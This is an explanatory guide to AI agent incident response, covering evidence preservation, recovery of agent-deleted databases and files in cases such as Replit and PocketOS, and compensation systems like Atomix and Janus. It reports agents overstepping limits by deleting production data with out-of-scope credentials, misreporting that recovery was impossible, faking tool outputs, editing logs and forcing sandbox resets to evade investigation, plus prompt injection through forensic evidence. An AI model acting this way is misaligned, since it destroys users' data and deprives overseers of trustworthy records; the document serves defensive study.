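According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback returns the project's files and the conversation with the agent to an earlier checkpoint. Messages written after the checkpoint, including any in which the agent explained a harmful action, disappear from the current conversation. The database stays as it is unless the user ticks an extra option, and a production database needs a separate restore. A user who rolls back with the default settings after an agent has wiped a database would therefore lose those messages from the conversation without recovering the data.

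After a rollback, the user can roll forward to a later checkpoint, but once they make new changes, the later checkpoints become part of a separate branch of the project's history. Exporting the conversation before rolling back is much safer. When Jason Lemkin recovered his database in July 2025, Replit's documentation described rollback as discarding the agent's conversation context along with database changes, according to the technology news site The Stack. Lemkin posted about the incident as it happened, but outsiders can't reconstruct it from his posts because he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

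According to Neon, whose database technology Replit uses for this feature, Replit resets the conversation to return the agent to what it knew at the checkpoint, so that its behaviour matches the restored project. But a platform could reset the agent and still keep a copy of the conversation for people to read. Reflex's *Restore Checkpoint* describes a tool that leaves the conversation visible after a restore.

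Restoring a checkpoint in the coding tool Kiro undoes file changes and discards context. But Kiro doesn't track file changes that its agent makes through terminal commands or Model Context Protocol tools, so a restore could discard the context that explains those changes while leaving them in place. Kiro also offers a simpler revert, which undoes only the file changes from the agent's latest turn.

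Rebuilding a server erases its disk, including any tools and notes an agent left there. OpenAI saved the storage of its package server, Artifactory, before the rebuild in July 2026, so its investigators could still examine it afterward.

It is better to move a poisoned memory somewhere the agent can't read it, and trace its copies, before deleting anything. Deleting the memory first removes the text that caused the incident, and perhaps the only record of when it arrived. It may also leave copies behind, and the responder no longer has the original wording to search for. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how text can pass from a memory into a plan, then into a summary and finally into a standing rule for later tasks. The survey covered 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair text derived from a memory in this way.

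### What waiting costs

How much damage a delay adds depends on the kind of harm. If a payment is still in a bank's queue, waiting may add none until the bank sends the money, so responders can copy the evidence first if they will finish before then.

Public data does more harm as more people find it. The malicious package that Anthropic's agent uploaded to PyPI reached 15 systems in about an hour. At that rate, another half hour online would have added seven or eight. Saving a copy of a package takes seconds, so there is rarely a reason to leave one online to preserve evidence.

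An agent that is still running can do a lot of harm in a short time. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got a highly privileged program running, and within 25 minutes they had also created an administrator account and taken control of other agents' test connections. If a responder had started copying evidence when the program appeared and waited 30 minutes for the copy to finish before cutting off access, that delay would have let the agents take the other two steps.

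### Snapshot first or revoke first?

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, written for customers of Amazon's cloud, recommends an automated sequence:

1. Copy the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to storage.
2. Attach a rule that denies everything to the agent's role, the named set of permissions under which it acts. The role itself stays in place so that investigators can examine it.
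3. Warn the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

This works well if the first step takes seconds. AWS's reason is that investigators then don't have to rely on the agent's own logs. The warning matters too, because a workflow that keeps waiting for a blocked agent may fail and disrupt others. But the denial covers only AWS, so an agent that also holds a key to a bank or mailbox can keep using that key until someone revokes it.

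The Salesloft Drift theft was a case in which revoking the token clearly had to come before saving evidence. The thieves needed only minutes to copy Cloudflare's support cases, so any time spent taking a snapshot of the Drift agent would have helped them. The snapshot would also have revealed little about them, because they worked from their own machines. The useful evidence was in Salesforce's logs, which revoking a token does not erase.

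*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same order when nobody knows where a compromise is hidden. Responders first revoke credentials, block outbound traffic and make shared storage read-only. They then save the logs and record digests of the model, prompts, tools and memory. Taking the snapshot first would be impractical because responders don't yet know which machines to copy. Dehghantanha also puts revocation before the snapshot.

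Revoking the agent's access first is the better default for a person working by hand. The main risk is that an agent still running may respond to the refusals by looking for another way in, or may fill its context with error messages until the software compacts the older text. Pausing the agent's machine at the same moment avoids both problems and, unlike shutting it down, preserves its working memory.

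### A rule for deciding

For each step they plan, responders can ask whether it would destroy evidence. If it wouldn't, or if someone can make a copy at the same time, they should act at once. Otherwise they have to compare two costs. If waiting does h of harm per hour, copying takes t hours, and losing the evidence would cost L, it pays to copy first when

h × t < L.

L includes extra investigation and the harm that results when victims or stolen credentials are never found. It is the hardest number to estimate, so it may be easier to work out L ÷ t, the hourly harm at which the two losses are equal, and judge whether the actual hourly harm is clearly above or below it.

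Suppose the accounts agent from the earlier example is still making unapproved payments, at about $9,000 an hour. A full copy of its machine takes 20 minutes, so copying it first would allow about $3,000 more in unapproved payments. Revoking the bank key stops the payments without altering the machine, so responders should revoke the key first, then pause the machine and copy it.

A $12,000 payment is due to leave the bank's queue in ten minutes. A colleague can note its reference and cancel it while the copy is running, since the bank keeps its own record of the payment.

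The 200 altered customer records are different, because restoring the old values would overwrite the ones the agent wrote. Staff should export the altered records first. The export takes ten minutes, and the errors cost about $300 an hour in misdirected orders, so the delay costs about $50. Without the export, staff would need about $1,500 of extra time to work out which customers the errors affected. Restoring first would be cheaper only if the errors cost more than $1,500 in ten minutes, or $9,000 an hour. If a few of the records controlled deliveries of medicine, staff could write down the wrong values and correct those records by hand straight away.

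Rolling the agent back to a checkpoint can wait until last. The agent is paused and has no access, so the delay does almost no harm.

### When the evidence itself is unreliable

An agent's explanation is a poor substitute for records. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his database, and nobody can check its claim that it "panicked" before deleting the database. Even reasoning stored at the time may mislead. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, providers of leading models often release only summaries of the reasoning, and studies have found that the reasoning itself often omits cues that shaped the model's answer.

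Agents can also alter the record of their actions, as Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. The agents faked tool calls by replacing part of the software that ran their commands. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused instead returned "SPOOFTEST" at once.

All the fakes they found were in obvious tests like this one, though they can't rule out subtler ones. The agents said they were trying to fool the program they expected to score their work, not people, but the result could still mislead an investigator. The transcript showed the agents preparing to fake a command, so a reader could tell where to start distrusting it.

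Some agents also edited or deleted logs inside their sandboxes, but OpenAI's transcripts didn't depend on those logs. Others tried to force a sandbox reset, which would have wiped recent activity from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that this had worked by 13 July, the end of the period they studied. However, most transcripts had small gaps, partly because of other resets.

OpenAI first planned to give the investigators only two days at its offices, but it later invited them back twice. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received 1,196 that OpenAI had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. Some transcripts were in both sets. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written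 each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could copy this check, since it doesn't rely on the company's word that the data are complete.

Investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Shutting down a model can therefore limit an investigation as well as the harm. OpenAI encrypted the model, so it may be possible to test it later.

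There was so much text that the researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their study is strong evidence that agents tampered with records, but much weaker evidence of how extensive the tampering was.

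Another risk of using AI to read evidence is that the evidence may contain instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports demonstrations in which plain text on a seized disk led a model to relabel photographs it couldn't see. In another, a note made the model send an internet request that could have warned the suspect. The model followed the note even after recognising and considering it. A hijacked agent's logs are likely to contain such text, because planted instructions hijacked it. A model that reads them should have no internet access and should work from a copy, and a person should check its findings against the original.

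Responders can also compare an agent's own records with each other. In OpenClaw, a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript may mean someone altered the transcript. Because the runtime log may last only a day, responders have to save both early.

### The EU's limit on altering a system

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities and investigate it. Under paragraph 6, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes.

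The provider must notify the authorities but does not need their permission. Because the paragraph restricts investigations, it doesn't clearly cover emergency steps such as revoking a key. It would cover changing a live agent's prompt to see whether the misbehaviour stops, if that could obscure the cause. A rollback done only as a repair is harder to classify. Reports are generally due within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the gravest disruptions. The first report may be incomplete, so a provider that needs to make changes can notify the authorities quickly.

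For now, the rule applies to few systems, if any. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the Act, including Article 73. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same postponement covers the duties to build logging into high-risk systems and keep the logs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted after the July 2026 amendments that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73.

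Many agents will remain outside the rule even then. An agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices, for example, doesn't resemble the main high-risk uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI's unreleased research model would probably have been excluded. A deployer that wants its agent platform to keep transcripts after an incident should therefore require this in the contract.

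## How are files and databases deleted by an agent recovered?

Once responders have saved the evidence, they can start restoring what the agent deleted. Their chances of recovering it depend mainly on whether a recent copy survives somewhere the agent couldn't reach. Since 2025, agents have deleted several live databases and large collections of files. Some owners got their data back within about two days, while others had to rebuild it by hand.

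### Four ways to keep an old copy

Engineers measure a recovery in two ways. The recovery point is the latest moment to which responders can restore the data, so anything entered between then and the deletion is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes before people can work again. If a company copies its database every midnight and an agent deletes the database at 14:00, the recovery point is 14 hours old, even if the restore takes only ten minutes.

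A snapshot is a copy of a whole disk or database at one moment. Railway, a cloud hosting company, describes a typical schedule in its guide *Backups*. It keeps daily copies for six days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If a customer runs all three schedules and notices a deletion the same day, they lose at most a day's work. If nobody notices for ten days, every daily copy dates from after the deletion, and the newest good copy may have been made a week before it. After a month, the only copy left from before the deletion is a monthly one, and up to 30 days of work may be gone.

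Many databases also keep a transaction log, which records each change in order. Point-in-time recovery starts from a snapshot and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as the second before the agent's command. DBOS sells a service that, according to its *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*, offers recovery down to a single transaction. Recovery is limited to the period the log covers, which is 24 hours for DBOS's free users.

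File versioning keeps earlier versions of each file, which can be restored if an agent deletes it. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox, a file storage service, whose version history Claude couldn't reach, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). A service that synchronised files without keeping their history would have copied the deletion to his other devices.

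With delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, a service hides the data at first and erases it only after a waiting period.

| Method | What responders get back | What they lose | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The whole system as it was at one moment | Everything entered since | The agent can delete the snapshot too |
| Transaction log | The database at any moment the log covers | Everything entered after that moment | The log was on the disk that the agent erased |
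| File versioning | Earlier versions of single files | Changes between saved versions | The history was in the folder that the agent deleted |
| Delayed deletion | The deleted item, intact | Nothing, if someone cancels in time | The agent overwrote the data, or used a command that skips the delay |

### Restoring to 14:02 without losing later work

Suppose an agent at the wholesale company deletes 200 customer records at 14:03. Staff notice at 17:02 and can use the transaction log to restore the database as it stood at 14:02. Restoring the whole database would bring back the 200 records, but it would also remove the 300 legitimate orders customers have placed since then.

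Staff can avoid this by restoring to a separate copy and moving only the missing records into the live database.

1. Pause new orders and save a copy of the live database as it stands.
2. Restore the 14:02 version as a new, separate database.
3. List the customers who are in the restored copy but not in the live database.
4. Use the log to take off that list anyone staff deleted on purpose.
5. Copy the others into the live database under their original customer numbers, so that their old orders still belong to them.
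6. Check the totals and reopen for orders.

Suppose the company had 5,000 customers at 14:02. The agent then deleted 200, and staff deleted three who had asked to be removed and added ten new ones, which leaves 4,807. Step 3 finds 203 missing customers, and step 4 takes the three that staff deleted off the list. The final total should be 5,007. If it is 5,010, staff have also restored the three who asked to be removed. The 300 orders stay in place throughout.

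If the agent has damaged most of the database, it may be easier to make the restored copy the live one and move the 300 orders into it, but more can go wrong. The restored copy's order counter is back at its 14:02 value. If the last order before then was number 8,000, the 300 orders are numbered 8,001 to 8,300, and the system would give the next customer number 8,001 again. Staff therefore have to set the counter to 8,301 before reopening. They also have to update the stock levels, and to switch off any program that charges a card when a new order appears, because it may charge the 300 customers twice. Passwords and keys that responders cancelled after 14:02 may work again in the restored copy, so responders have to cancel them again.

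*AI Resilience Part 5*, by the backup software vendor HYCU, sets the same aim of restoring what should be true now without erasing legitimate work. But software can't always work out what should be true. If an employee re-entered a deleted customer by hand to take an order, merging the restored data into the current database creates two records for that customer, and somebody has to decide which to keep.

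### Replit, July 2025

During a code freeze, Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. According to Fortune, the agent wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and Lemkin concluded that Replit users had no way to enforce one. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his 20 July complaint that the agent had just broken another freeze, seconds after his previous post.

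By 19 July, Lemkin had recovered his data with a rollback, although the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. If he had believed it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that Replit still had, and the saved version might have expired in the meantime. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The safest way to check is to ask the host what copies exist and restore one separately, since rolling back the live system can also destroy evidence.

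Lemkin had another reason to check the result, since the agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, according to The Register. A table full of records is therefore weak evidence that a restore has worked, so it makes sense to compare a few records with an outside source, such as old emails.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced several changes, including better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The most useful change was probably the automatic separation of development and production databases. Customers depend on the production database, so an agent confined to the development database, where developers build and test, can do much less harm even if it ignores its instructions. The separation fails if the agent finds a key to the production system, as an agent did at another company nine months later.

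### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, PocketOS's host.

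The agent found a Railway token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used the token to delete the production volume in a single call that took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane published his account on Saturday the 25th and wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. Some coverage confuses the two dates. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), for example, gives the day of the post as the day of the deletion.

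According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same call deleted both. PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars.

PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. This was slow, and a payment record may show who paid but not which car they had booked. Companies that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

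Railway then recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

That half hour was only a small part of the total recovery time. Crane publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes his reply that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Leib writes that news of the recovery came on Sunday, so PocketOS went about two days without its data, even though the restore was quick. An emergency contact at Railway with the authority to start a restore might have saved most of that time.

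Railway apparently used its "disaster backups" to recover PocketOS's database after an AI coding agent deleted it, though Abdelwahab never states this outright in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. According to that account, Railway keeps these backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own. Before the recovery, Jacobs had mistakenly concluded in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS had no independent backup. The deletion had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, so Crane could not tell what still existed.

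By Sunday, the rental companies had been working with the three-month-old copy for a day or more. Friday's data didn't include the bookings they had made or re-entered since, so PocketOS presumably had to merge those bookings into it, much as the wholesale company did with its 300 orders.

### What a 48-hour delay covers

Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted through its dashboard, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, which erased volumes immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all API deletions and has also delayed the deletion of backups.

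The delay would have been long enough for Crane, who noticed the loss within minutes. It is less reliable over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on Friday, Railway can erase it at 17:00 on Sunday, before most staff return to work. A 72-hour delay would last until 17:00 on Monday.

The delay also doesn't help if someone deletes the tables inside a database but leaves the volume in place. After the PocketOS incident, the owner of a children's science education business lost bookings, customer details and financial records this way. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post by docrocket-mad, doesn't mention an agent, but an agent with access to the database could run the same command.

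The owner had no backups and asked Railway for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. A reply marked as the solution said that Railway could recover a deleted volume but couldn't reverse a command run inside a database. The owner pointed out that a customer who had read about the disaster backups might reasonably have expected more. It is safer to keep separate backups than to rely on a host's emergency copies.

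As a last resort, the owner was trying to decode the transaction log to reconstruct the lost records. They had copied the database's files before restarting anything, which was the right decision because a running database can overwrite both old log entries and the disk space that held deleted data.

Delayed deletion doesn't protect against overwriting, because nobody has asked the service to delete anything. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, another Railway customer, denseflux, describes asking an agent to install a new program alongside a live application. The agent created an empty database for the program but mistakenly connected the program to the production database, and the production data was gone. The customer's cheap plan didn't include backups, and Railway's support bot replied that the company doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions".

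### A partial recovery and a reported total loss

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) recounts a Reddit post by a developer who, in July 2026, gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database, which was hosted on Supabase. The agent ran a tool that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool needed a scratch database that it could empty, and the agent gave it the live one.

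The tool cleared all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews, and began rebuilding them from outdated instructions. Two tables disappeared altogether because those instructions didn't include them. The developer could restore most of the content from backups and other places where it survived, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. An application's code can usually recreate its empty tables, which may make the database look repaired, but it can't restore the data people have entered since.

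A September case seems to have ended worse. A developer asked Claude Code to update a mirror, or second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 links to folders elsewhere on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project, according to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. In 103 seconds, it deleted 7,332 files from the mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

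The developer used Git, a program that records every version of a project's files. But Git keeps its local history in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that folder too. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. Git makes it easy to send a copy to a remote server, and an up-to-date copy would have saved the project, but the developer hadn't sent one.

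Both accounts come from the developers' own posts. Nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost in the second case, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer has since deleted the post.

### The television series that no agent deleted

Another widely reported loss probably didn't involve an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, from a production company's server. Gil (2026) points out in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

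*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. An investigation backed by a named executive is better evidence than unnamed sources, so the case doesn't belong in a count of agent incidents.

The incident is still a useful example of a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but there was no copy of the edit to restore, so editors had to re-edit every episode. The producers could recreate what they had lost, but not in time for the original broadcast date. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports that the premiere moved from 22 November into 2027.

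### What separated the recoverable cases

| Case | What survived | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A saved version on Replit's platform | Lemkin recovered the data by 19 July |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A three-month-old copy, then Railway's own backups | PocketOS got its data back after about two days, apparently in full |
| Supabase website, July 2026 | Some backups and data in other places | The developer could restore most of it |
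| 48,218 files, September 2026 | No up-to-date copy elsewhere | The file history was lost |
| Baude's notes, November 2026 | Dropbox's version history | Baude recovered the files |

In the successful recoveries, another company's system held a recent copy that the agent had not destroyed. The amount of data made little difference to the outcome. PocketOS got back the database its whole business ran on, while the developer with the damaged Git folder lost a history that a single remote copy could have saved.

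A backup is not enough if the agent can delete it along with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how the agent wiped two and a half years of a website's records and their backup snapshots, although it reports "a happy ending of sorts". Keeping a copy in a different building adds little protection if the same token can erase it. The backup needs its own credentials, which the agent must not be able to read or use.

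The copy must also be recent, and somebody has to know that it exists and how to access it. PocketOS had a recent copy on Friday afternoon, but it took until Sunday for somebody to know both that it existed and how to access it. Lemkin almost didn't find out that he could recover his data, because he relied on the agent's answer.

These cases don't show how often recovery succeeds, because most became public when an angry or embarrassed owner posted about them, and people who recover their files quickly rarely post. A company can learn more about its own chances by running a drill. Staff assume that the agent has deleted everything it can with every credential it can find, then restore the system from what would be left and time the recovery.

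## When can a second action cancel the first?

A company can restore its own data from a backup, but an order that an agent has placed with a supplier needs a cancellation, which is a compensating action. Several groups have recently adapted the database theory of compensating actions for agents.

### Steps and their reversals

Long database jobs can hold up shorter ones that need the same data. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a series of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga finishes or compensating transactions run to repair what the unfinished saga left behind.

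Each step T therefore has a compensating step C. If nothing goes wrong, the saga runs as

T1, T2, …, Tn.

If step Tj fails, it runs as

T1, …, T(j−1), C(j−1), …, C1.

Suppose the accounts agent from the earlier example handles a customer's larger order as a saga with three steps. T1 changes the customer's record from 10 boxes a month to 100, T2 orders 90 more boxes from a supplier, and T3 books a van. No van is free, so T3 fails. C2 then cancels the supplier's order, and after that C1 sets the record back to 10. The compensating steps run in reverse because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If C1 ran first and the supplier then refused to cancel, 90 boxes would arrive for a customer whose record showed an order of 10.

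The theory assumes that a failed step has no effect, so the sequence contains no C3. But an agent's request can go through even if the reply is lost, so a responder should ask the van company whether it has a booking. In many agent incidents, the agent completes every step, and a person decides afterwards that it shouldn't have. The responder then needs the whole series from Cn back to C1, and no error message will trigger it.

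### Why compensation is not time travel

Compensation adds a new event but doesn't erase the old one. Other people can see the customer's record at 100 boxes as soon as T1 finishes, before the saga ends. A colleague who sees it might offer the customer a bulk discount, and setting the record back to 10 doesn't withdraw the offer.

The compensating step can also fail, perhaps because the supplier has already packed the boxes and no longer accepts cancellations. An agent that can place orders may not have permission to cancel them. Once responders have revoked the agent's credentials, it can't run its own compensating steps, so somebody has to run them from another account.

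Running a compensating step twice can do new harm. If C1 subtracts 90, a second run takes the record from 10 to −80. Setting the record to 10 gives the same result however often it runs, but it still does harm if the customer has since asked for 20. A request to cancel the customer's latest order could cancel a genuine replacement the second time, so it's safer to give the order number. Idempotency keys add protection at services that accept them.

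### Who supplies the compensating step?

In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes each compensating step in advance. That is harder with an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan and carry out a task together, such as booking a trip. For each operation, the system records the inputs, outputs and reasoning, the action that would reverse it, and the other operations it depends on. When something fails, the system follows these dependencies to find the operations that need compensation. In one planning problem, a traffic alert disrupts a man's errands before a wedding, and the system works out which parts of his journey and later stops have to change. A responder could use a similar record of dependencies to reverse an agent's faulty actions and leave its correct work alone.

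SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating action for each tool and the inputs it needs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this dependence. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for all the completed actions in reverse order. Ordinary code runs the reversal. It gets each action and its compensating action, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", from the developer's settings or the tool's own description, and asks a language model only if neither source has them.

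If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification and point out that no compensation system can help with an action that can't be reversed. But a responder still needs to know that the action happened, and RAC would treat a sent email like a harmless search. In the published pseudocode, RAC stops and reports an error at the first compensating step that fails, which leaves in place the effects that the remaining steps would have undone.

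On customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, RAC and SagaLLM succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 45% to 90% for a plain agent. Declining a task also counted as a success if the agent left nothing half done. The two systems differed more when Perera and colleagues added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In one, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. Across the three tasks, RAC succeeded in eight of nine runs, SagaLLM in four and the plain agent in none.

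SagaLLM's main weakness was that it planned again from the start when something unexpected happened. In a scheduling task with permanent machine breakdowns and no budget limit, it went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. With a real supplier, each compensation could be a cancellation request.

The comparison has weaknesses. Each figure for the added tasks comes from three runs, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would work. RAC's advantage also depended on the model. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, no system completed the group booking in three attempts.

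### Holding back what nobody can cancel

Since no second action can unsend an email, some systems delay the email until the rest of the task has succeeded. Atomix (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) does this through adapters, small programs that sit between the agent and each tool. A developer labels each tool's effects in its adapter. Reversible actions, such as a hotel reservation, run immediately and have a compensating step. Atomix holds irreversible actions and tells the agent that they are in a queue. If the task succeeds, it releases them. If the task fails, it discards them and runs the compensating steps for the reversible actions.

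Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a task that included an email and had to be abandoned for one of five reasons:

- a tool failed
- the agent had tried several plans at once and chosen another
- data that the agent had relied on had changed
- a final check rejected the task
- the task ran out of time

They ran 100 trials for each reason on each of seven set-ups, including Atomix, and counted the emails that went out anyway.

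| Set-up | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel, an older method that reserves first and confirms later | 0 |
| Locks combined with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running the task again | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Saga compensation let out every email that should have been stopped under four of the five causes. It let none out when the final check rejected the task, presumably because the check came before the email. Every set-up delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking every email.

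Sagas were bound to do badly in this test because they send the email first and can't unsend it. Two older methods did as well as Atomix, so the test is stronger evidence that holding emails works than that Atomix is the best way to do it. The older methods needed about 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix's result also depends on correct labels; the 300 emails were sent under the wrong one. Like a gateway, Atomix misses any call that doesn't pass through it. The program that coordinates the agents must also report accurately when earlier work has finished. In another test, it reported too early, and all 200 transactions took effect in the wrong order. If a task includes two irreversible actions, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the second can fail after the first has gone out.

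Holding actions back matters less when they are reversible. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in a set of retail tasks. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects behind, compared with 53% for checkpoint replay and 7% for saga compensation. The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay could easily be chance.

Atomix would not have stopped the accounts agent from emailing its price list. None of the agent's steps failed, so Atomix would have treated the task as successful and released all 40 emails. In a test with 22 invalid transactions, it let all 22 through until the researchers added a check designed to catch them, which stopped them all.

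### Checking the whole task first

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes in a separate copy of the files and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also tracks which data each action came from. At the end, the system checks the task as a whole, then either applies the changes and releases the actions or discards them all.

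Reviewing an agent's steps together before they take effect can catch problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent investigating an outage may read a log that contains a password, summarise it, and draft a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the message may reveal the password. In another example, a clean-up command stays inside its permitted folder but would delete an unusually large number of files, so Cordon discards the deletions before they reach the real folder.

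Chen and colleagues tried 45 risky tasks. A plain agent caused harm in all 45, methods based on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. But they built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so it would probably do less well against unfamiliar ones. Cordon also undid five prepared failures in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then resume its work in all 15 checks. That speed applies to local changes. Chen and colleagues don't claim that Cordon can undo an action it has already released to an outside service. In that case, Cordon keeps a record for whoever has to compensate for the action.

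*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) is mainly concerned with keeping a record that lets an outsider later check each decision to allow an agent's step. It writes the proposed step and the decision into a signed log before the step can take effect. Developers label each step's effect and register a compensating action where one exists. If a task fails, Janus runs the compensating actions in reverse order and sets aside any that fail.

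Arslan killed the coordinating program 225 times, in scenarios that included a failed compensation, and the resumed tasks ended as they would have without the interruption. In a smaller test, the agent paid out five loans before a later step failed, and it refunded all five. The main experiment used 50 invented loan applications and a limit of €5,000. When the model's instructions stated the limit, the model approved no loans above it, with or without Janus. When only Janus's rules contained the limit, the model approved six loans above it. The agent paid all six without Janus and none with it. Arslan points out that a three-line check of the amount would also have blocked these loans. Janus's advantage is that it records why it refused each one.

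Janus relies on the amount that the agent declares, so it can't detect when that amount is false. Text planted in one application led the model to record a €40,000 request as €4,000. In a version of the test that approved every application, Janus allowed the €4,000 payment.

| System | Who supplies the compensating step | When an outside service sees the action | What happens there if the task fails |
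|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | As each step runs | The system asks the service to reverse earlier steps |
| RAC | The developer, the tool's maker or a language model | As each step runs | The same, but RAC skips tools with no known reversal |
| Atomix | The developer who writes the tool's adapter | At once if reversible, at the end if not | It reverses the first kind and never sends the second |
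| Cordon | Nobody, for actions still in the outbox | After a check of the whole task | Nothing, unless Cordon had already released the action |
| Janus | The developer who registers the step | At the end through its gateway, or as each approved step runs in programs that cooperate | It discards held actions and reverses those that have run |

These tests don't measure one drawback of holding an action until the end of a task. An agent can't use a supplier's answer to an email that is still in the outbox, so a company has to divide its work into tasks that can finish without a reply, and an irreversible action can go out at the end of each one.

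### When nothing is in place beforehand

All five systems record or intercept an agent's calls, so a company has to install them before the agent acts. A responder who installs Atomix after the price list has gone out can't use it to recall the list.

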